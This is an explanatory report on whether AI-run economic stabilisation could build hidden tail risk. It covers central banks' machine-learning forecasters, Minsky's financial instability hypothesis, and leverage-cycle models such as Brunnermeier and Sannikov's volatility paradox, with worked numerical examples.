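# Could AI-managed economic stability build up hidden tail risk?

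## What is AI-managed economic stability, and what would hidden tail risk look like?

AI-managed economic stability is a hypothetical situation in which artificial intelligence systems do most of the work of keeping an economy's output, jobs and inflation steady. Governments and central banks do that work now, through decisions on interest rates, spending and lending that economists call stabilisation policy. A central bank raises its interest rate when prices climb too fast, which makes borrowing more expensive and slows spending, and it cuts the rate when firms are laying people off. A government can spend more or tax less in a slump. Stabilisation is hard because economic figures arrive late and are later revised, and a change in the interest rate can take a year or more to have its full effect. An AI system that processed the data faster and forecast better might make recessions rarer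 and milder.

AI-managed stability could encourage people to take more risk. If recessions became rare, households might take on bigger mortgages, banks might fund more of their lending with borrowed money, and investors might buy more assets that look safe only because nothing has gone wrong lately. When a crisis did come, they would all be deeper in debt. The idea is much older than AI, and the American economist Hyman Minsky built a theory on it, but AI makes it more pressing because it could bring a calm that is longer and more convincing than any before.

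Volatility is how much a quantity such as output growth or a share price typically moves, and it is usually measured by the standard deviation. If growth follows a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points, it is between 0% and 4% in about two years out of three. Tail risk is the chance and size of rare, very bad outcomes, which lie in the tail of the distribution. Volatility in ordinary years may not reflect tail risk at all.

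Leverage is assets divided by equity, the owners' own money. A bank with 100 of assets, 95 of them bought with borrowed money, has 5 of equity and a leverage of 20. If its assets rise by 1%, the owners earn 20% on their stake, which is why leverage tempts people when markets are quiet. If the assets fall by 5%, they lose their whole stake. At a leverage of 10, the same fall would cost them half of it.

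Hidden tail risk, finally, is tail risk that grows while the usual measures of stability stay good or improve.

### How far AI is already involved

Central banks use AI today to prepare decisions, and officials make them. The best-documented case is the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. Since the end of 2022, its staff have used a machine-learning model of inflation in preparing monetary policy (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*). The model is a quantile regression forest, which consists of many "trees", each built from a different random part of the data. Each tree sorts past periods into groups of similar periods through a series of yes-or-no splits, for example on whether wage growth was above some level. To make a forecast, the model uses the inflation that followed the past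 periods that the trees group with the present one. It keeps the whole spread of those outcomes and not just their average, so it can give a range, in this case the band between the 16th and 84th percentiles.

The ECB's version uses about 60 variables covering inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions. Staff compare its range with the official projection. When the projection sits near or below the bottom of the range, they take it as a warning that inflation may come in higher. That happened for the second and fourth quarters of 2025, and inflation came in 0.2 percentage points above the projections. When the projection sat near the middle of the range, it was more accurate. This record covers only four quarters, and the economists reporting it work for the bank that built the model. Regardless of this record, the model has the practical advantage that staff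 update it several times a quarter, while the official projections appear once.

The Czech National Bank has gone a similar way because, its governor Michl (2026) says in *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, its older models failed in the inflation of 2022. These were DSGE models, which use equations to represent a whole economy. Czech inflation peaked at 18% that year with the bank's key rate at 7%, and the DSGE model's recommended rate was 8%, 9%, 10% or more. The board held at 7% and pressed for a strong currency instead, and inflation reached the bank's 2% target in February 2024. Michl also calls the easing of world commodity prices crucial, so the episode can't settle whether the model's advice was bad. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's own quantile regression forest, released in April 2026.

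The same bank has compared its economists with a machine on nearly equal terms. Since 2023 the economists have estimated growth in the current quarter using all the bank's models plus their own judgement, while a random forest of 1,000 simple models has made its own estimate on the same day from the same data, without human help. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the economists missed by 0.21 percentage points on average and the machine by 0.22. The governor presented the result in a lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. He said that "the judge remains human" for now, but he expects the machine to outperform the economists soon.

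Use of AI is more uneven at other central banks. The Bank of Ghana uses machine learning in its inflation and growth forecasts so that policymakers can spot changes and respond sooner, according to B&FT's *BoG targets faster policy response* (2026). Germany's Bundesbank has a model that evaluates euro-area central banks' public statements, while discussion at the US Federal Reserve is more about how AI will affect inflation, according to Cingari's *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*. In October 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that central banks expect AI to matter most in cybersecurity and much less in monetary policy, as summarized in CEO Magazyn Polska's *Banki centralne stawiają na AI* (2026). Two years earlier, the BIS had said that AI should not replace humans in setting interest rates, as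 Reuters' *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024) reported.

Nobody has AI-managed stability yet, but it could arise in two ways. A law or board resolution could put an AI system in charge of the interest rate, and researchers have trained AI policymakers of this sort in simulated economies. AI could also shape policy without being given formal control. Mustacchi (2026) writes in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that "AI does not need to make a decision to influence one," since a system that selects the trends and risks a board considers has already shaped the board's reasoning. AI-managed stability therefore means, in this report, stabilisation policy that AI systems set, or shape so strongly that officials mostly follow them.

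In 2022 the Czech board rejected a model's recommendation. A usable test of whether an economy is AI-managed is whether such refusals have become rare, regardless of who legally holds the vote. That could happen once a system has out-forecast the staff for some years, because a governor who overruled it and was wrong would be blamed more than one who followed it and was wrong. This is a guess about institutions, though, and the present evidence shows only forecasting tools that do about as well as good economists.

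### The argument in five claims

The case that AI-managed stability would build up hidden tail risk is a chain, and each link can fail separately.

1. **AI policy lowers volatility.** Better forecasts and quicker decisions would have to make output and inflation swing less. The Czech contest doesn't get that far, since matching the economists at estimating the current quarter is not the same as steadying the next eight. There may also be a ceiling. Michl cites a BIS working paper that traced 85% of the movement in Czech inflation between 2000 and 2023 to global factors, and no national policymaker, human or otherwise, controls those.

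2. **Calm raises leverage.** Suppose a bank keeps enough equity to survive a fall in its assets of three standard deviations. If asset values have a standard deviation of 2% a year, it needs 6 of equity for every 100 of assets, a leverage of about 17. If the standard deviation halves, 3 is enough and leverage doubles to 33. The bank has followed the same prudent-sounding rule throughout. Whether real banks and households behave like this, and how strongly, is an empirical matter.

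3. **Leverage makes crises larger.** Let the assets of that bank fall by 10%. With 6 of equity, it ends up 4 short of what it owes. With 3, it ends up 7 short, and its lenders take the loss. The lenders may have debts too, and banks that sell assets in a hurry push prices down for everyone else.

4. **The usual measures miss this.** Volatility over the past few years would look excellent, by construction. Newer tools don't automatically do better. A standard quantile regression forest assembles its range from outcomes in its training data, so it can give no weight to a slump deeper than the deepest one in that data.

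5. **Regulation does not offset it.** Supervisors can require banks to hold more equity in good times, or cap the size of mortgages relative to income. If they tightened such rules as fast as the calm tempted banks to borrow, leverage would never build up. AI might help them do it.

It is a mistake to accept or reject the whole chain of claims at once, as people who discuss the subject tend to do. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the full argument about a 17% chance. That number is only an illustration, and the claims are matters of degree. For example, leverage might rise a little, or regulation might offset half of the rise. The last two claims are also linked, because supervisors who can't see risk building up have no obvious moment to act against it. A 17% chance of a severe crisis that arrives without warning is serious enough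 to consider, though it is not a prediction that the crisis will happen.

### Two economies with the same average

The claim about measurement is the strangest of the five because it means an economy could become more dangerous without close observers noticing. A small made-up example shows how this could happen.

In Economy A, yearly growth follows a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points. In Economy B, growth in 98 years out of 100 has a mean of 2.3% and a standard deviation of 1 point. In the other two years, which occur at random, output shrinks by 10%.

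Over many centuries, the two have almost the same mean and standard deviation. B's mean is 0.98 × 2.3 − 0.02 × 10, or about 2.05%. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, has two parts. Variation among ordinary years contributes 0.98 × 1², or 0.98. The 12.3-point gap between an ordinary year and a crisis contributes 0.98 × 0.02 × 12.3², or about 2.97, which is three quarters of the total even though crises occur in only two years out of a hundred. The variance is therefore 3.95, and the standard deviation is 1.99.

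| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, long run | 2.0% | 2.05% |
| Standard deviation, long run | 2.0 points | 1.99 points |
| Underlying standard deviation in years without a crisis | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Years in which output shrinks | 16 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 5th percentile of growth | −1.3% | +0.4% |
| 1st percentile of growth | −2.7% | −10% |
| Chance in any year of a fall of 10% or more | about 1 in a billion | 1 in 50 |

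Policymakers judge a regime on about twenty years, not many centuries, and B has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of going twenty years without a crisis. In such a period, B looks twice as steady as A and, by growing 2.3% a year against 2%, ends up with about 6% more output. One crisis undoes this lead. Growth of −10% is 12 points below an average year in A, and B gains only 0.3 points on A in an ordinary year, so it needs forty ordinary years to make up the loss.

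Suppose a country starts out as A, hands its stabilisation policy to an AI system, and becomes B. After twenty years, its economists compare the periods before and after the change. They most likely find that volatility has halved, a drop that will usually pass standard tests of statistical significance. Recessions have nearly vanished. All the figures they would normally publish are correct and show improvement under the new regime.

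Twenty years without a crisis are only weak evidence that a crisis has become unlikely. If the yearly chance of a crisis is p, the chance of twenty years in a row without one is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the twenty years therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 14%, or one crisis every seven years. They are consistent with both Economy A's one-in-a-billion risk and Economy B's one-in-fifty risk. Excluding B's 2% at the same confidence level would take 149 years without a crisis.

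A better statistic doesn't necessarily help them. Many institutions now track growth-at-risk, a low percentile of the forecast distribution of growth, usually the 5th, to measure bad outcomes rather than the average. Yet B's 5th percentile is +0.4% and A's is −1.3%, so B looks safer even to an analyst who knows both distributions perfectly. The crises make up only the worst 2% of years, so the 5th percentile misses them. The 1st percentile does show the danger, but estimating it takes far more data than twenty annual figures.

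Some people would accept B's risk of a rare disaster because its output shrinks in only 3 years out of 100, against 16 in A. But nobody in the example gets to make that choice, because the risk is hidden from them.

The example has two limits. First, its crises strike at random with a fixed probability, while the argument about AI is that the calm itself raises the danger. The example therefore shows that a build-up could stay hidden but gives no reason to think one would occur. Second, it assumes that the economists look only at growth figures. Real economists can also look at how much households and banks owe, how much equity backs that debt, how fast house prices are rising, and what happened in other countries that borrowed as heavily. If those signs give enough warning, the risk in an economy like B need not stay hidden for 149 years, or even for twenty.

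## Why did Minsky think calm leads to crisis?

Crises struck at random in Economy B, but Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) thought that real financial crises grow out of the calm before them. His financial instability hypothesis is that long prosperity moves an economy from safe ways of financing itself to fragile ones, until a small setback can start a crisis. Minsky was a boy in Chicago when the Great Depression began. He spent most of his career teaching at Washington University in St. Louis, where he also worked with a local group of banks. In *Can “It” Happen Again?*, Minsky (1982) credited those bankers with improving his understanding of how the economy works. The “It” is another Great Depression.

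### Three kinds of borrower

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by comparing their income with the payments due on their debts. A hedge borrower can pay both the interest and the principal (the sum originally borrowed) from income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not all the principal, and so needs new loans to repay old ones. A Ponzi borrower can't pay even the interest from income, and has to borrow more or sell assets to cover it.

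The word "speculative" is slightly misleading, since these borrowers need not be gambling. A government or a sound company that keeps renewing its short-term debt is a speculative borrower. So is a bank, although the printed paper lists banks among the "hedge units", apparently by mistake.

Suppose three firms each owe 100 and must repay 6 of principal every year. At 5% interest each must pay 11 a year, and at 9% each must pay 15.

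| Yearly income | At 5% interest (5 + 6 due) | At 9% interest (9 + 6 due) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Hedge | Speculative |
| 8 | Speculative | Ponzi |
| 4 | Ponzi | Ponzi, borrowing 5 a year to pay interest |

None of the firms has done anything between the two columns. The example assumes the new rate applies to the whole debt at once, as it would if the loans were short-term or had floating rates. A firm with a long loan at a fixed 5% would stay in the first column, so the length of loans matters as well as their size.

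Lenders finance the third firm because they expect its income or the value of its assets to rise. Suppose investors value the firm as the sum of its future income, discounted at the interest rate, and expect that income to grow by 2% a year. At 5% interest the firm is worth 4/(0.05 − 0.02), or 133, which is more than its debt of 100. At 9% it is worth 4/(0.09 − 0.02), or 57. Minsky writes that tight money makes the net worth of Ponzi borrowers "quickly evaporate". This happens because most of their value comes from income far in the future, which a higher interest rate discounts more heavily.

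Minsky summed up his hypothesis in two theorems, though the 1992 paper offers no formal proof of either. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others. If hedge borrowers dominate, a disturbance tends to die out. The more speculative and Ponzi borrowers there are, the more likely the economy is to amplify it. The second is that over a long period of prosperity, the economy moves from stable regimes to unstable ones.

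### From calm to crisis

After a crisis, people who remember it keep their debts low and hold plenty of cash. As the good years continue, firms that borrowed more make higher profits than their competitors, who then copy them. Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part II*, quotes two reasons Minsky gave for why borrowing becomes riskier. When most borrowers are safe, short-term loans are plentiful and cheaper than long-term ones, so firms are tempted to use them. Good times also make lenders less averse to risk, so they accept thinner safety margins. A firm that replaces a ten-year loan of 100 at 5% with a one-year loan at 3% saves 2 a year, but it has to find a lender for the whole 100 again every year.

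The United States after 1945 was Minsky's main example. Households and businesses came out of the war with a lot of cash, and the memory of the Depression kept them careful with it. Their debt-to-income ratios climbed back to pre-Depression levels only as the fear wore off, around the mid-1960s. Minsky calls 1948 to 1966 an era of largely tranquil progress, perhaps the most successful in American economic history.

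A crisis then needs a trigger, such as a rise in interest rates or a fall in income. Often the trigger is the central bank raising rates to curb the boom's inflation. Higher rates normally discourage borrowing, but speculative and Ponzi borrowers can't cut back, because they need new loans to meet payments on the old ones. Some of them have to borrow more as rates go up, which pushes rates up further. When lenders refuse, the borrowers must sell assets to raise cash. When many sell at once, prices fall, and other borrowers' assets no longer cover their debts. If wages and the prices of goods fall too, even careful firms suffer. The hedge firm in the table has an income of 12 and owes 11. A 10% fall in all prices cuts its income to 10.8, but it still owes 11.

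In a 1975 book, as Tymoigne summarises it, Minsky argued that people near the peak of a boom believe new policy instruments and the "great sophistication" of the economists advising on policy have put crises in the past, so taking on debt seems safe. An AI system that had kept inflation and employment steady for fifteen years would be such an instrument. It would also be more convincing than a committee of economists, because anyone could check its forecasts against the outcomes.

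### How rescues prevent depressions and reward risky finance

Minsky had to explain why the United States had gone more than thirty-five years without a depression even though its finances had become so fragile. He argued that two stabilisers had prevented one. *Minsky's Analysis of Financial Capitalism* (Papadimitriou and Wray, 1999) identifies them as Big Government and the Big Bank.

Big Government stabilizes the economy by supporting profits. Minsky took from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki the result that, in a simplified economy where workers spend all their wages and there is no foreign trade, total profits equal investment plus the government's deficit. Suppose firms invest 20 and the deficit is 2. Profits are 22, enough to cover debt payments of 17. Then a slump cuts investment to 12. If the government is small and its deficit rises only to 3, profits fall to 15 and firms as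 a group can't make their debt payments. If the government is large, tax receipts fall much further and benefit payments rise much more, which might raise the deficit to 8. Profits would then be 20, and firms could still pay.

The Big Bank is the central bank acting as lender of last resort. It lends to institutions that private lenders have abandoned, so they don't have to dump their assets and prices hold up. The US Federal Reserve mostly stood aside in the banking crises of 1929–33. It stepped in during the credit crunch of 1966, for the first time since the war, and again after the collapses of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 and Franklin National Bank in 1974, and after a failed speculation in silver in 1980. Each time, Minsky found, a financial disturbance and a rescue were followed by a recession, a larger government deficit, and a recovery with faster inflation that set up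 the next disturbance. *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (Minsky, 1986) examines several crises in detail, including some in commercial paper (short-term company debt), municipal bonds and property trusts.

The rescues worked, in that no depression followed. But they also "validated" the risky financing, in Minsky's term, because the borrowers who had taken the most risk survived and kept their gains. Suppose two banks earn 4.5% a year on their assets and borrow at 4%. The cautious bank holds assets worth 10 times its equity and earns 9% a year on that equity, while the bold bank holds 20 times its equity and earns 14%. If both reinvest their profits, ten years of calm multiply the cautious bank's equity by 2.4 and the bold bank's by 3.7. If a crisis then cuts asset values by 8%, the cautious bank loses four fifths of its equity and the bold bank fails. If a rescue limits the fall to 2%,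 both survive, and the bold bank still has 17% more equity than the cautious bank for every dollar each started with.

In this example, the rescue leaves the bold bank in business and larger than its rival, even though neither banker expects a rescue or behaves differently because of one. Whether people also take more risk because they expect protection is the separate question of moral hazard.

This is the part of Minsky's work closest to AI-managed stability, since an AI system could take over both smoothing ordinary ups and downs and emergency lending. It could spot a failing bank earlier and time the lending better. If it did both jobs well, risky ways of borrowing would survive one disturbance after another and spread. Minsky observed that after the mid-1960s the authorities needed "ever greater and more frequent interventions" to head off serious trouble. The hidden tail risk would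 be the chance that one day the necessary rescue is larger than the authorities can carry out, or than voters will accept. Minsky wrote about human officials, so this is an inference from his account.

Minsky nevertheless thought a worse crash was avoidable, and wrote that "It", his name for another Great Depression, need not happen. He expected that avoiding it would cause inflation, because the rescues and deficits that stop a crisis also pump money into the economy, and that fighting the inflation would then set off the next crisis. An AI system instructed to hold inflation at 2% would face the same dilemma, and more debt would make it worse. But Minsky's prediction about inflation fits the 1970s much better than the two decades after 1985, when inflation was low although governments still ran deficits and central banks still made emergency loans. He may have underestimated how long a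 well-run system can keep both inflation and crises under control.

### Why don't lenders stop it?

Lenders stand to lose money on fragile borrowers, so they should charge risky borrowers more, or turn them away, long before the whole economy becomes fragile. Minsky knew this, and his 1992 paper describes bankers as sceptical of enthusiastic businessmen. This is a good objection, and it isn't enough to answer that bankers are foolish, because they have strong reasons to be careful.

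Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues (2015), in *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis*, use a formal model to show how calm can lead to crisis even when investors update their expectations rationally. As good outcomes come in, investors in the model become more optimistic, increase their leverage, and move into projects they had previously thought too risky. When a downturn comes, more of them default and the losses are greater.

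A small calculation shows how strong this learning can be. Suppose lenders begin by thinking it equally likely that they live in a safe economy, with a crisis in 1% of years, or a dangerous one, with a crisis in 10%. Their estimate of the yearly risk is 5.5%. Twenty years without a crisis should raise their probability that the economy is safe to 87% and lower their estimate of the yearly risk to 2.2%. If a crisis costs them half of a loan, the extra interest they need to cover that risk falls from about 2.8 percentage points to 1.1. So lenders do charge for the risk, but they base the charge on the same calm record that encourages borrowers.

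This supports less than Minsky's full claim. The lenders in the calculation have reasoned correctly and will usually turn out to be right. The danger has not changed in either economy, so their optimism makes a crisis more costly if it comes, but not more likely. Minsky thought calm made crises both more costly and more likely. Bhattacharya and colleagues bring their model closer to his view by adding that each investor ignores how its own risk-taking and possible default affect what everyone else pays to borrow. As a result, investors together take more risk than is good for them. This problem remains even if a lender prices its own loans perfectly, and it is the main reason for regulation in the model.

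*Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle*, an earlier version of the same work, says that the VIX fails to pick up the build-up of risk because options traders share the general optimism. The VIX is an index of the share-price swings those traders expect. An AI system that used market prices to judge financial risk would take in the same optimism.

If an AI system took over policy, lenders might also decide that earlier crises no longer count, since they happened under human policymakers. Minsky would have expected lenders to treat the new regime as safe because it has had no crises, even though having less data to go on should make them less certain about the risk and therefore more careful.

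### Does the whole economy get deeper into debt?

Minsky started from the individual firm. A firm that borrows to invest has more debt relative to its income until the investment pays off. Lavoie and Seccareccia (1999) objected in *Minsky's Financial Fragility Hypothesis* that debt need not rise relative to income for all firms taken together, and that data from Canada and other rich countries gave the hypothesis only weak support.

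One objection to Minsky's account uses Kalecki's result, which Minsky accepted, that firms' investment spending comes back to them as profit. Suppose firms borrow an extra 20 and spend it on new factories. The builders and suppliers spend their wages in shops, and the money returns to firms as 20 of profit. Firms owe 20 more and have 20 more in the bank, so their net debt hasn't changed, but their income has gone up. A boom can therefore make firms as a group look safer. Stockhammer (2025), in *Two types of Minsky cycles*, accepts this and explains that Minsky's story also needs households to save a larger share of their income as the boom goes on. If they save 5 of the 20, only 15 comes back to firms, and firms' net debt rises by 5.

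Tymoigne makes the objection part of the mechanism. When firms invest, profits come in higher than planned and debts look lighter than expected. Firms and bankers conclude that they have been too cautious, so they aim for more debt next time. He calls this the paradox of leverage and argues that over a long expansion debt payments eventually grow faster than profits, although he admits that this is not automatic. In *The problem of increasing fragility in the “financial instability hypothesis”*, Corbisiero similarly argues that investment takes time to turn into profit, and that during a euphoric expansion nothing guarantees that debt will grow more slowly than equity in the meantime.

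An economy can also become fragile with no change in its ratio of debt to income. If the hedge firm in the table had to repay 30 of its 100 each year instead of 6, it would become a speculative borrower, even though its debt and income would be unchanged. Debt totals are one of the warning signs that could reveal the hidden risk in an economy like B before long, but they would miss this change. Economists would also need to know when the debts fall due and who owes them.

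The objection has less force for mortgages. When a family borrows to buy an existing house, the money goes to the seller and need not lead to a new factory or new profit. Household debt was central to the crisis of 2008, but Minsky wrote mostly about business investment. Wray, one of his best-known followers, concedes in a recent talk, *Minsky’s Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, that none of the recent crises has really been about financing investment. Wray's own fear about AI is the debt that pays for data centres, including cases where banks lend borrowers the money to make their payments. Such lending is Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense, but it has nothing to do with AI systems running economic policy.

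### What tests have found

Minsky left no single model to test, and Stockhammer counts seven families of models built on his work. Stockhammer also notes that Minsky never settled what ends the boom. Minsky sometimes attributed the end to a central bank raising rates and sometimes to nervous commercial banks. An AI policymaker could avoid the first cause but not the second.

To test whether booms and busts arise from inside the economy, Stockhammer checks whether investment raises debt and debt holds back investment. In a simple system of two variables, let *a* and *d* be the effects of investment and debt on their own growth, and let *b* and *c* be their effects on each other. The system swings back and forth by itself only if (*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc* is negative. Since a square is never negative, *b* and *c* must have opposite signs and be large enough to outweigh the squared term.

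Most studies test only one of the two forces, usually whether indebted firms invest less. Stockhammer reports a study he did with colleagues that tested for both. For business debt, the estimated effects had the expected signs in six of seven countries, though they were not always statistically significant. They implied a cycle of about eleven years, longer than an ordinary business cycle. A second study, using American data going back to 1889, also found cycles driven by corporate debt. Neither study found such cycles for household debt, because more household debt went with higher output, not lower. Stockhammer concludes that household debt mostly follows house prices, which have their own cycles because past gains attract buyers.

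There is decent evidence for one part of the hypothesis, the interplay between business debt and output. But the tests don't measure whether a calmer economy leads people to borrow more, which is the part that matters most for AI-managed stability. An economy could have eleven-year debt cycles whether its policymakers were good or bad.

### Does suppressing volatility always store up trouble?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his writing on rare events, and the political economist Mark Blyth made a much wider claim in *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011). They argued that complex systems, including economies and governments, become extremely fragile while showing no visible risks when someone has "artificially suppressed" their volatility. They added that the longer the blow-up takes, the more harm it does. Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility* briefly summarizes their argument.

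Their evidence consists of cases and analogies. The main cases are the financial crisis of 2007–8 and the uprisings of 2011 in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, where long-lasting regimes had looked stable. The article includes these systems because they blew up. A fair test would also count the calm systems that stayed calm and the turbulent ones that collapsed anyway. Some of Minsky's history doesn't fit their argument. Serious depressions came regularly before the Second World War, when governments did little to smooth the economy, and none came in the thirty-five years after it, when governments did a great deal.

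The claim also requires something to build up during the calm. A dictatorship that silences protest may well build up anger, but a thermostat that holds a house at 20 degrees doesn't build up a heatwave. For the economy, Minsky thought it was debt, which economists can at least count. He still wanted governments to stabilise the economy, but he wanted them to restrain finance as well. *Macroeconomic Fragility Effects of Financial Innovation* (Papadimitriou, 2026) describes this arrangement as institutional "ceilings and floors", which deregulation and the search for higher returns tend to weaken.

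Taleb and Blyth are more persuasive when they argue that variation carries information. In a boom, all three firms in the table pay their lenders on time, the Ponzi firm with borrowed money. A mild recession would show which firms can't pay without new loans, while the losses are still small. A policymaker skilled enough to prevent mild recessions would remove that test, and bank supervisors would have to find the weak borrowers by examining their accounts.

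## Can lower volatility cause bigger crises when everyone acts rationally?

Minsky's account relies partly on fading memories and growing optimism, but calm can raise leverage without either. Suppose a lender always holds equity equal to 2.5 standard deviations of its yearly asset returns, so that its leverage is 1/(2.5 × volatility). If volatility falls from 4% to 2%, its leverage rises from 10 to 20.

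If a lender's assets fall by 8%, it loses 80% of its equity at a leverage of 10 and survives. At a leverage of 20, the loss is 160% of its equity, so its creditors lose money too.

Most of the argument about AI-managed stability depends on whether the fall would still be 8%. If the policy that halved ordinary volatility also halved the worst fall, to 4%, the lender would lose 80% of its equity at a leverage of 20, the same as before. The loss as a share of equity is the size of the fall divided by 2.5 times volatility, so it depends on how many standard deviations the fall is. An 8% fall is two standard deviations when volatility is 4%, and four when it is 2%. Stabilisation therefore makes the crisis worse for the lender if it shrinks ordinary shocks more than rare ones. An AI system might well handle ordinary shocks better, because it would have many more of them to learn from, but nobody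 has measured this.

A rational lender would often earn less on average if it held enough equity to absorb the 8% fall too. In the example about rescues, the cautious bank earned 9% a year on its equity at a leverage of 10, and the bold bank earned 14% at a leverage of 20. Suppose the 8% fall strikes in 2% of years. Even if creditors charge in full for the losses they would bear, the fall costs the cautious bank an average of 1.6% of equity a year and the bold bank 3.2%. A bank that knew the odds exactly would still earn an average of 3.4 points a year more by choosing the higher leverage.

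Ordinary volatility made a leverage of 20 a bad idea earlier. At that leverage, a 5% fall destroys all the equity. If returns follow a bell curve around zero, a fall of 5% or more happens in about one year in ten when volatility is 4%, but in fewer than one year in a hundred when volatility is 2%. The rare shock is then the only remaining reason for caution, and it is too rare to outweigh the profit.

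### Risk that the financial system creates itself

The 8% fall in the example comes from outside, but in a real crisis the lenders' own attempts to sell cause part of the fall. Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014) built a model around this in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* and named its best-known result the volatility paradox.

The model economy has two groups. "Experts" stand for banks and the firms they finance, and households lend to them. Experts use capital more productively than households do. In the main numerical example, a unit of capital yields 0.11 of output a year in experts' hands and 0.07 in households' hands. Experts can raise money only by issuing safe debt, so their own net worth has to absorb every loss. Everyone understands the economy and forecasts it correctly. The only outside disturbance is a stream of random shocks to the capital stock. The standard deviation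 of these shocks, the outside risk, can be set at any level.

A loss then spreads in rounds. The leverage of 5 and the price fall of 0.4% below are illustrative.

1. A shock destroys 1% of the capital. Experts with a leverage of 5 lose 5% of their net worth.
2. To reduce their risk, they sell capital to households, who pay less because they can produce less with it.
3. The price of all capital falls by 0.4%, which costs the experts another 2% of their net worth.
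4. They sell more, the price falls by a further 0.16%, and so on.

If each round of losses on capital is a fraction φ of the one before, the total loss is 1/(1 − φ) times the original shock. When φ is 0.4, a 1% shock becomes a loss of 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.67%. When φ is 0.9, it becomes a 10% loss.

In normal times φ is zero. Experts with plenty of net worth pay out their excess profits, and after a small loss they pay out less until they have recovered. Nobody has to sell, so the price of capital doesn't move. Forced sales begin only when a large shock, or a run of bad ones, means they have no payouts left to cut. Someone who measured volatility in normal times would therefore find only the outside risk, and the tail risk would stay hidden even though nobody had made a mistake.

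When outside risk falls, experts feel safer, pay out more of their profits, and keep a smaller financial cushion. The table shows results for the main example, some computed from figures Brunnermeier and Sannikov report. A crisis is any time when experts have had to sell some capital to households, and the results in years assume that the model's interest rates are annual.

| Outside risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
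|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' leverage in normal times | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Highest extra volatility from price movements | 6.6% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Highest total volatility | 16.6% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of time in crisis | 14% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Average time from normal conditions to crisis | 24 years | 32 years | 26 years | 3 years |

The paradox is that outside risk falls a hundredfold across the table while the extra volatility that the system itself creates hardly changes. That extra volatility depends mainly on how far prices could fall if the experts were ruined. Capital is worth 1.2 a unit if experts can hold it forever without constraint, and 0.8 if households have to hold it. Smaller shocks don't narrow that gap, and because recovery from a bad patch is never certain, fear of a fall to 0.8 lowers the price well before it gets there. Making households worse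 at using capital in the model raised the extra volatility. Smoothing output wouldn't by itself give banks better buyers for their assets in a panic.

The result is weaker than its name suggests, because crises in the table don't get bigger. When outside risk drops from 10% to 1%, the highest total volatility falls by more than half and the economy spends about a quarter as much time in crisis. But the contrast between crises and normal times grows. Volatility in a crisis reaches 1.7 times its normal level in the first column and 7.5 times in the third. In the last column, crises come every few years but pass quickly. In a draft, Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2012) wrote that low outside risk makes the system "more prone to systemic volatility spikes". In the abstract of the published article, they claim only that the risk persists, which fits these numbers better. The stronger claim has some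 support in a variant with more cautious experts, where the extra volatility rises as outside risk falls.

Foresight also protects the experts. Across the table, a lender following the rule of 2.5 standard deviations would have increased its leverage a hundredfold. The experts increase theirs less than fivefold, because they know forced sales could hurt them however small the outside shocks become.

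The result depends heavily on two conditions. First, there must be some economy-wide risk that experts can't insure with anyone else. If they could hedge all of it, the instability would disappear. Second, borrowing must stay cheap as leverage rises. In another version of the model, lenders have to pay to check what a defaulting borrower really has left, and they pass the cost on by charging 1 percentage point more interest for each unit of leverage above 1. Leverage in normal times is then 1.4 whether outside risk is 10% or 0.01%, so calm no longer makes anyone borrow more. This shows that the answer can depend on how sharply creditors raise interest rates as leverage rises, but not that real banks would ignore calm, because their leverage is far higher than 1.4. In the model, contracts that let experts insure each other against individual losses remove the extra cost and bring back high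 leverage.

Judging by the table, people are probably better off in the calmer economy, since capital spends less time with people who use it badly and the worst turbulence is milder. Financial frictions, including crises, still leave total welfare about 7% below its maximum when outside risk is 1%. Brunnermeier and Sannikov warn that their model leaves out the harm crises do elsewhere, for example to jobs. If that harm is large enough, it would count most against the economy in the last column, which has frequent short crises.

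### When rules tie leverage to volatility

Experts in that model choose their own cushion, but many real financial firms use something closer to the 2.5-standard-deviation rule. They estimate their value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely, and hold equity in proportion to it. The estimate shrinks when markets are quiet, which lets the firms increase their leverage.

*Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability* (Adrian and Boyarchenko, 2012) puts this kind of rule into a model of a whole economy. A financial intermediary (roughly, a bank) may not have leverage above 1/(α × volatility), where the regulator chooses α. Setting α to 2.5 gives the opening example. The intermediaries consider only their immediate returns and barely mind risk, so they always borrow up to the limit. If their net worth falls too low, they default on part of their debt, households lose some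 of their savings, and consumption drops sharply.

In simulations of this economy, unlike in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's table, intermediaries are more likely to get into distress within six months when current volatility is lower. But the outside shocks in this model are always the same size, and volatility changes because of what intermediaries and households do. The simulations therefore show that a quiet spell is a bad sign within one economy, but not that an economy with smaller shocks is more dangerous than one with larger shocks, which is the comparison a country would face if it handed stabilisation to an AI system. The intermediaries are also short-sighted by assumption, so this is a less pure case of rational people building up risk. Leverage by itself is a poor warning sign, because some simulated intermediaries stay highly leveraged for long periods without trouble and others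 fail at fairly low leverage.

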